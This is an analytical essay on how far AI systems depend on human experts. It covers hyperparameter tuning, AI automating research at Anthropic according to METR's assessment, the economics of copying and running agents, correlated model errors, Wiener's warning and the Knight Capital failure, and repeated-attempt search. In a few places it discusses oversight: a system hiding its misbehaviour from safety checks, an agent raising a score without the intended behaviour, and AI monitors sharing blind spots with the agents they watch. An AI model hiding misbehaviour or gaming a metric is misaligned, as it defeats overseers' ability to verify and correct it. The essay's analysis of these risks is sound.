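Henderson and colleagues ended by calling for algorithms that work without such careful adjustment. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described a good candidate, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, published in *Nature* in 2025. DreamerV3 used a single fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, and generally did better than algorithms that experts had tuned for each kind of task. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples to copy. Collecting diamonds takes a long chain of steps, including making tools that are needed to make later ones.

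DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings that predicts what will happen after each action, then practises inside those predictions. Much of its stability comes from fairly simple arithmetic. One device replaces a large number x with

sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

so that a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9. A second device rescales the program's expected future rewards according to their recent spread. Without them, people would have to adjust the settings whenever a new task paid out in larger or smaller numbers, which was the problem that stopped DDPG from learning the half-cheetah task.

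People still had to do some work for each task. The Minecraft program earned rewards for twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, and someone had to list them. Every task also needed its own training run, as with AlphaZero. But the specialist knowledge about network sizes and update steps, which took up much of the 2017 study, was built into the algorithm once and didn't have to be reworked for each task.

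Language models remove more of the tuning work. A user can describe a new task in a sentence or two, and the model attempts it without further training. The user doesn't have to choose a learning rate or write a reward, or know what either is.

The best reply from those who argue that AI is brittle is that people still tune these systems, but in different ways. Some rewrite prompts until the model stops making a certain mistake. Others select the training data or build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. For example, the small language model that learned to design rockets relied on the interface and scoring formula that Simonds supplied.

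### Counting the human choices

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes measuring how narrow a system is by how much of this human work it needs. Kriuk says a system shows adaptive intelligence "to the extent that it requires no human-specified tunable hyperparameters", provided it also performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks. Narrow systems leave many settings to their users. Systems with automatic tuning leave fewer, although the tuning program has its own settings. An adaptive system would leave none, and Kriuk accepts that no such system exists yet.

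The proposal comes from one author's independently published monograph, but it is useful because it involves counting the decisions a practitioner has to make. Kriuk's list includes the type of network, its depth and width, the method of updating the weights, the batch size, the loss function and the rule for when to stop. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such decisions, and sometimes several hundred.

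Kriuk argues that large language models still depend on human tuning, even though they cover a very wide range of tasks. Kriuk counts choosing a prompt template as choosing a hyperparameter, along with deciding which documents to retrieve for the model, and writes that "The human has been moved, not removed." Kriuk adds that a frontier model in 2026 needs far more people to build and run it than a narrow model did in 2016.

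The result depends heavily on whether one counts human choices per system or per task. Suppose a developer makes 500 choices in building a language model, which then handles 10,000 kinds of task with one prompt each. Building the model takes ten times as many choices as building a narrow system that needs 50. But the model needs only 1.05 choices per task, including the prompt, while 10,000 narrow systems would need 50 each. Kriuk's observation about staff numbers is a per-system count. The per-task count is the right one for judging how fast AI can spread to new tasks, and by that count the language model is nearly fifty times less dependent on people.

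It's also doubtful that every prompt counts as tuning. A new employee also needs to be told what to do, and nobody calls the employee narrow for that reason. Stating the goal in a prompt is different from reworking the prompt thirty times to get around the model's weaknesses. In the Princeton reliability study, the most accurate agents kept most of their accuracy when the researchers reworded the requests, so the exact wording decided only a minority of cases on those tasks.

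Kriuk also complains that a language model cannot change its own structure. It remains a large neural network even when a problem suits a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model. This is true of the weights, but a language model with access to a computer can write a program that fits a decision tree and then use it, so the limitation matters less.

The number of choices on Kriuk's list doesn't show who has to make them. Anyone who obtains a finished model benefits from all its developer's decisions without having to understand them. A fraudster who uses a language model to write letters, for example, makes almost none of the choices on the list. The need for expertise is therefore a weak barrier to misuse of abilities that a model already has, though it is a stronger barrier to new abilities, which someone must still develop.

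### AI that does the tuning

AI models now do much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes code for the company's researchers, runs their experiments and helps analyse the results. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much of AI research is done by AI.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made its estimate. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. The rating scale, from Epoch AI, resembles the one for self-driving cars and runs from no AI involvement, through assistance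 and collaboration, to AI leading the work under human supervision and finally to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but was fully autonomous in none of it.

Anthropic's models rated their own importance here, and outsiders can't easily check whether "led" means what an ordinary manager would mean by it. But an error in the raters' standards would probably affect February and August alike, so the rise is more believable than the figures themselves. Even if the true August figure was half as large, AI would still have gone from leading almost nothing to leading about an eighth of the work within six months.

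The number of tasks AI leads is also a poor measure of speed. If AI led a quarter of the tasks, the other three quarters could still hold up the whole project. METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measure, therefore looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes.

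METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR thought the true speed-up in capabilities could well be nearer 1.3 or 3.

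*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers brought the figure down to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

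The unreleased models make a difference to the pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when the Mythos model appeared, and otherwise the old rate of progress. With the internal models included, that reading no longer fits. ("RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again.)

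METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration over the following year. These findings concern well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much.

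Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, which is the finding that matters for the argument about experts.

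METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had withdrawn a planned check on how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. These disclosures suggest METR was candid, but they can't replace the evidence.

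Anthropic's own documents partly corroborate this. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the company might already have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

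### How much faster the researchers are

To double the rate of progress, AI must make researchers more than twice as fast, because progress doesn't depend only on their labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the speedup required. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. The growth in training compute had not sped up, so better methods had to account for the whole acceleration. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in methods at two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour L and computing power for experiments C. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

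L^0.5 × C^0.5

If C stays on its old path, doubling this rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day. This is consistent with the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models.

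That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of the added value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave reasons to doubt even those figures. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

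The volume of code is a more objective measure, but it has problems too. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, found that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, an eightfold increase would mean that researchers' output had more than doubled under every standard economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and coding agents may well write longer code than people do.

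*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to METR's attribution of that acceleration to AI. METR had ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as an explanation, but experiments need computing power too. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more machines to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

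This argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the redactions make it hard to check what it did. It also depends on what counts as a cause, since Tadepalli says the company bought the extra machines because AI had made them useful. But the brittleness view holds that a shortage of experts limits how fast AI can become dangerous, and if Tadepalli is right, a company with capable AI has plenty of research labour and runs short of machines instead. It can buy more machines, and the world's supply of them is growing quickly. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI research should restrict the computing power it uses, which would make little sense if experts were the main constraint.

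### What is left to people

If an engineer tells an AI agent to raise a model's score on a test, the agent can change a setting, retrain the model and compare the two scores. This is the kind of work that Henderson and colleagues described. The engineer still has to choose the test, and if it is a poor one, the agent may raise the score without getting the behavior the engineer wanted, as with Irpan's flipped block.

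Choosing what to work on is a different skill, and there is less evidence about it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating and ranking ideas. But they cite a 2025 experiment in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark.

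A benchmark score shows clearly whether a method has worked. Safety is harder to measure, and Chan and colleagues warn that a system might hide its misbehaviour, making it hard to tell whether a safety method had worked. Safety research may therefore be harder to hand over to AI than tuning a model for a higher score.

Anthropic still needed people to train its models, too. As of October 2026, AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw early signs that such contributions might come soon.

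The brittleness view also depends on experts stopping dangerous projects. Chan and colleagues describe how automation could weaken that check. AI agents produce more experiments and code than people have time to review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. A company might also employ fewer researchers, which would leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a few people. Automation could also help with oversight, because agents keep far more detailed records than humans do and other AI systems can read them.

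At Anthropic, AI already does most of this reading. According to IT之家, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for closer inspection, and staff review about 50 of them.

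## What copying and speed add, and where they stop helping

Once a model works, its owner can copy its weights exactly, at almost no cost. Copying spreads the cost of training over all the copies, and many copies can work at the same time and pool what they learn. Copying alone does not widen what the model can do, so a thousand copies of AlphaZero's chess model still cannot play Go. The copies also all have the same faults.

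### Paying for training once

Suppose training costs T, and running the finished model through one job costs R. The total for n jobs is T + nR, so each job costs

T/n + R

If training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $10 per job, a single job would cost about $1 billion in total, but a hundred million jobs would cost only $20 each. Human expertise doesn't get cheaper this way, because every new surgeon has to go through medical school. Somebody who downloads or steals the model's weights pays only the running cost.

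R is also falling. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a $10 job would cost 77 cents a year later. This can help a criminal even if the newest models get no cheaper, because last year's best performance may be good enough.

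Only software is cheap to copy. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that factory workers have to build each robot from components. If a model learned to do most manual work tomorrow, its owner could copy it at once but would have to wait for factories to build the robots it would control.

### How many copies could run

The number of copies that can run at once is

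available computing power ÷ computing power one copy needs

Here "computing power" means chips and their memory, though electricity can be the scarce resource. The amount one copy needs varies because a group of chips can serve many agents from a single set of weights in memory, but adding agents slows each of them down.

The owner of a computer system has to choose between running more copies of an AI agent and running faster ones. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures this trade-off. The benchmark replays recorded coding jobs of up to 200 steps and finds how many agents a system can run while each produces at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. At 20 tokens a second, an agent writes about six times as fast as a person talks, and at 180 it writes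 more than fifty times as fast.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on all the AI chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. High-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they used projected memory shipments to calculate the equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips. They then multiplied that number by how many agents one GB300 can run.

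Epoch AI summarises the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once for the most capable current models. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. Together, the agents could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million people. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers.

The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model with downloadable weights. The ratio of the two estimates implies that an agent using a top model needs between 11 and 58 times as much hardware. This matters for misuse because a group that controlled one millionth of the hardware could run at most 171 agents on a top model, and it probably could not get the weights for one. The same group could run 1,900 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would work as many hours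 as about 8,000 full-time staff.

These figures are for chips projected to exist by the end of 2027, and delays in building data centres could leave some of them idle. They are also based on every chip running agents, but companies need many chips for training and experiments. When Li and Bye estimated revenue, they assumed that only a fifth of the computing power would do paid work. A fifth of the estimate for top models is 7 to 34 million agents. No one controls all the chips, either. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

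Hours are also a poor measure of work. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an earlier and rougher calculation, limited its count to tasks that AI could already do. The newer figures need the same restriction, because if a model always fails at a certain job, running a hundred million copies of it won't get the job done.

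The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with measurements of how well each chip runs agents. Over the year to mid-2026, this capacity grew by a factor of 4.6, doubling about every five and a half months. Raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6, so each unit of it could run about 1.8 times as many agents (4.6/2.6) at the end of the year as at the start.

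Part of the reason is that an agent spends much of its time waiting for a chip to fetch weights and earlier text from memory, so faster memory and better links between chips can help more than faster arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that gains in running models can be much larger than raw speed suggests. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, because NVIDIA's engineers tuned the GB300 for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that the H200 may have more room to improve. The measurement also leaves out the electricity for cooling and networking.

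Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow because chip designers can't repeat a large jump every year. But the amount of new computing power sold each quarter still doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

It is less clear whether a newcomer could get much of this capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply, which would tend to make computing power expensive for everyone, including criminals. By October, Li and Bye thought a glut was possible. A glut would increase the risk of misuse, because owners of idle chips have a reason to rent them cheaply and ask few questions.

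### Pooling what copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks the most important advantage of copies is that they can learn together. Identical copies of a digital model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights. In his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts this with human education, which he calls "a slow and painful process". A teacher can't transfer the connections in their brain to a pupil, so the pupil has to imitate what the teacher says and does. Hinton had made the same argument in Cambridge in May 2023, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) records.

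If n copies start with the same weights θ, and copy i's data leads it to change them by Δᵢ, then every copy moves to

θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in two copies, and one copy's data would raise it by 0.04 and the other's by 0.02. The copies average the two changes, and both set the weight to 0.53. For a single small step of training, the result is exactly the same as if one copy had trained on both sets of data. A thousand copies can therefore get through a thousand sets in the time one copy needs for one, and all of them end up with the combined result.

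In talks, Hinton has estimated that a spoken sentence carries about a hundred bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. He compares this with the roughly one trillion bits that each copy of a model with a trillion weights shares when the copies average their changes, which is ten billion times as much.

The comparison measures how much data moves between copies, which can be very different from how much they learn. Lin, Han and colleagues found in *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017) that 99.9% of the numbers exchanged in this kind of training were redundant. Without those numbers, the copies would still exchange ten million times as much data as a sentence carries, so the finding doesn't overturn Hinton's point. But a sentence can convey far more than its hundred bits suggest, because the listener draws on what they already know. A driver who hears that the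 bridge ahead is out will take another road. A network that knows nothing about bridges might need thousands of examples to learn to do that, and would change billions of weights in the process. A fairer comparison would be how much each learner improves at the task, but nobody has a good general measure of that.

Averaging also requires that the copies have the same design and stay close to one another, since the average of two models that have trained separately for a long time can be worse than either. Each additional copy also helps less. A copy's change is partly useful and partly an accident of the data it trained on. Averaging cancels the accidental part, but once that has mostly gone, doubling the number of copies hardly changes the result.

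Developers do train language models this way. Thousands of chips process different text and combine their changes after every step, which is how chatbots came to have, by Hinton's estimate, thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. But most models stop learning when the developer releases them, so if one copy finds a useful trick while answering a customer, the other copies don't acquire it.

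An agent can get around this by writing the trick in a file that other agents read, but that is communication by text, the slow channel in Hinton's comparison. The developer can also train the next version on records of what the copies did. This pools their experience, but only later and only if the developer decides to do it. A few products come closer to Hinton's description. Google, for example, has trained the word prediction in its phone keyboard by training the model on each phone with the user's typing, then averaging the weight changes the phones send back.

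Pooled learning is the benefit of copying that an ordinary attacker is least likely to get. Someone with a thousand copies of a downloaded model would need the hardware to train it, a way to score the attempts and some skill to combine them, none of which is needed to run the copies as they are.

### The price of being identical

People often improve a judgement by asking several others and averaging their answers. This works because their mistakes partly cancel, and it works less well if they tend to make the same ones. Suppose each of n advisers gives an estimate whose error has variance σ² (the average squared size of the error), and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then

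(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0, it would be σ²/n. So the group is as good as a smaller group of independent advisers, whose number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a thousand copies with r = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding another million copies wouldn't help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. With r = 0.5 the limit is two. Exact copies that receive the same input, with no randomness in their answers, have r = 1, so any number of them counts as one adviser.

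Using different models should lower r, but by less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

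Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors, as expected. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a different measure and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that on creative tasks, language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

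The 60% can't be used as r in the formula because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. A second experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a better idea of the practical effect. They simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, the share that no firm interviewed would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. With language models, it was around 20%, which is what one would expect if between five and six firms chose independently, since 0.75 to the power of 5.6 is 0.2.

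Some of that agreement is probably correct. All the firms had the same job description, and good recruiters would also all reject a hopeless applicant. If every firm ranked applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter and turn down the other 75%. The simulation shows how much applying to 20 firms falls short of giving an applicant 20 independent chances, but it doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

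Voting among copies has the same problem. Suppose each copy answers 70% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote among 101 copies would almost always be right. But suppose all the copies share a misconception that makes them get 20% of the questions wrong, and the other 10% of their answers are wrong because of random slips. Voting corrects the slips, so accuracy rises to about 80%. Adding more copies doesn't raise it further, because they all vote for the same wrong answer on the remaining questions.

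Shared mistakes are a concern for developers who use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that the markers overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A marker accepts a wrong answer when it would have given that answer itself. Companies, including Anthropic, increasingly rely on AI to monitor their agents, and a monitor that resembles the agent may miss what the agent missed.

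Shared faults also affect how many failures happen at once. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each work for a different company, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure on any day. An average of ten will fail per day, whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, there will be between three and twenty on almost every day, and the companies can deal with them as they come. But if the copies always fail together, all 10,000 will fail on one day in a thousand, on average, and none will fail on the other days. Insurers and repair crews who could handle ten failures a day would then be overwhelmed.

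*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that if essential institutions depend on shared models, failures may become correlated "rather than remain isolated". The paper does not treat this as enough for an existential catastrophe, and rightly says that a failure in many places still has to spread and outlast the attempts to stop it.

An attacker can also cause such a day on purpose by finding one weakness like KataGo's. Identical copies do help the defender, because one repair can fix them all, though KataGo's case shows how hard a repair can be to find.

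Correlation between copies matters less when a checker can identify a success. In an attack, for example, the target's response can show whether an attempt worked. The copies then don't need to reach a majority, and one that tries something different may be enough. But if all the copies share a blind spot that hides the answer, they can all miss it.

### Acting before anyone can intervene

Speed creates a different danger from copying. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave the classic warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that people can always correct a machine because people built it. He argued that they may be able to understand what it is doing in principle, but not soon enough for that to be useful.

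Wiener did not assume a machine with general intelligence. His example of a learning machine was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play but was still clumsy in the endgame. He wrote that machines could outdo people at a task without surpassing human intelligence in any way, which is close to the scale view of narrow systems.

Wiener was more concerned with whether people would know when to intervene than with whether they could. He compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the brain doesn't get signals about the body's position, so the patient falls over. A factory owner may have a working off switch, but if the machinery runs faster than anyone can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles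 before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The damage from a fault of this kind is roughly

damage per minute × minutes until someone stops it

The time people take to stop a faulty system includes noticing the fault, working out the cause and choosing a remedy. Making the system a thousand times faster does not speed up any of these steps. If they take as long as before, the system does a thousand times as much damage.

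On 1 August 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a program that could not learn and only sent share orders to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the causes in an October 2013 order.

The program received customers' orders and broke them into smaller ones. Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it in the code. In 2005 the firm moved the part of the program that counted how many shares had already been traded, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move because nobody was using it.

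In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to install the new code on one of the eight servers that ran Knight's software, and no second person checked the work.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent out small orders without stopping. The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. A person making one trade every ten seconds would have made 270 in that time.

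Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened. The firm had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

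By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the program ran. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

The Knight case closely fits Wiener's account. Knight's staff could have shut the program down at any moment, but they did not know what it was doing. The case also fits the scale view's claim that a system need not be clever to do harm. The program's one narrow skill was trading quickly, but it was connected to the market and had the firm's money behind it. That connection mattered as much as the speed, because an equally fast and faulty program with no authority to trade would have cost Knight nothing.

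The same case also suggests a reply to Wiener. Another program could have kept up with the trading program even though a person could not. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate automatic controls, including a working limit on the firm's total exposure. Such a limit could have halted trading within the first few minutes. Machines can monitor other fast machines if someone has decided beforehand what to forbid. That decision is easy for a trading firm, which can set a maximum in dollars. It is much harder to make for an agent that can write software or send email, because a harmful action may look just like a harmless one until its effects appear.

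### Jobs that have to wait

Speed helps only with the parts of a job that can go faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument about processors in 1967, and it applies equally to an AI that has to deal with the physical world. If a fraction s of a job cannot go any faster and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose an engineering project takes ten days, nine at a computer and one waiting for a laboratory test, so s is 0.1. An AI that does the computer work ten times as fast finishes the project in 1.9 days, a speed-up of 5.3. At a hundred times the speed, the project takes 1.09 days, a speed-up of 9.2. Even an AI that did the computer work instantly would have to wait a day for the test, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

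This is the formula for the effective number of advisers in another form, with s in place of r and k in place of n. When the part that doesn't improve is a tenth, whether it is a delay or a shared error, a thousandfold increase in k or n gives a gain of 9.9, and no increase can give more than ten.

The tenth of the project spent waiting can sometimes be shortened. Simonds replaced test flights with a simulator, so the model that learned to design rockets never had to wait for a launch. An engineer can also drop a test or run several at once. In the ten-day project, cutting the wait from one day to half a day doubles the limit on the speedup, to about twenty times. These shortcuts work as long as the simulator is accurate and the dropped test was unnecessary, which someone eventually has to check by flying the rocket.

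Amdahl's law applies to how soon one job finishes, not to how many jobs finish. Suppose a fraudster's agents write to a thousand people and each person takes a day to reply. The agents can't make anyone reply sooner, but they can wait for all the replies at the same time. The fraud takes about as long with a thousand victims as with one, so the fraudster gets nearly the full benefit of copying. Break-ins are similar when the targets are separate. Copying helps much less when each step needs the result of the one before, and no number of agents can shorten a week-long laboratory culture to an hour.

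AI research has many such steps, and the limits on copying there bear most directly on the fear of runaway development. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them. Doubling progress requires dividing the work into different parts and combining the results, and skill at doing this may not improve as fast as the number of researchers grows.

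There could be a ceiling even if the work divides perfectly. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and it may be impossible to replace that with more thinking. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula that economists use for this situation. With equal weight on research labour L and computing power C, both measured relative to today's, it gives the pace of progress as

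(½L^−0.2 + ½C^−0.2)^−5

If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the first term disappears and the pace approaches 2⁵, or 32 times today's, which is close to Forethought's figure of about 30. With a million times as many researchers, the pace would be 24 times today's.

Cotra's calculation of how fast Anthropic's researchers must be working used L^0.5 × C^0.5, which has no ceiling, so a million times the labour would mean a thousand times the pace. For small changes, though, this formula gives almost the same results as the other one. Doubling the researchers raises the pace by 41% in Cotra's formula and 40% in the other, a difference nobody could detect in the records of real companies. We therefore can't use past experience to determine which formula would hold for a million copies.

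The choice greatly affects how fast AI could eventually improve, but has less effect on whether people could lose control of it. At 30 times today's pace, ten years of progress in AI software would take four months.

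## How search turns rare success into frequent success

Someone who has many copies of a model can give them all the same problem and keep whichever answer works. One copy can also make the same number of attempts in turn, which takes longer but is just as likely to produce a working answer. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds can be high even if each attempt will probably fail.

### One success or an unbroken run

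Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that every attempt succeeds is

pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 attempts without a failure. A model that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

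Two people can therefore disagree about how good a system is and both be right, because they need it to succeed at different rates. A mathematician looking for a proof or a thief trying to break into a computer needs only one success and can discard the failures. An airline that lets an agent handle refunds needs nearly every attempt to work, because each failure reaches a customer.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs c/p. With a success rate of one in a thousand and attempts at ten cents each, that is $100. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the searcher needs to budget for about three times as many attempts. A tenfold cut in the price of running the model lowers the average cost of a success by the same amount as a tenfold rise in its success rate.

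### When more attempts add nothing

In the formula, p is the chance of success on one particular problem. A benchmark score is an average over many problems, so using it as p can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose a model solves 2% of a set of 100 problems when it tries each one once. If it has a 2% chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each will solve about 87 of them. But if it always solves two of the problems and never solves the other 98, 100 attempts at each will still solve only those two. A few repeated runs can distinguish these cases. Ten attempts at each problem would produce about 20 successes either way, but they would be spread over about 18 problems in the first case and only two in the second.

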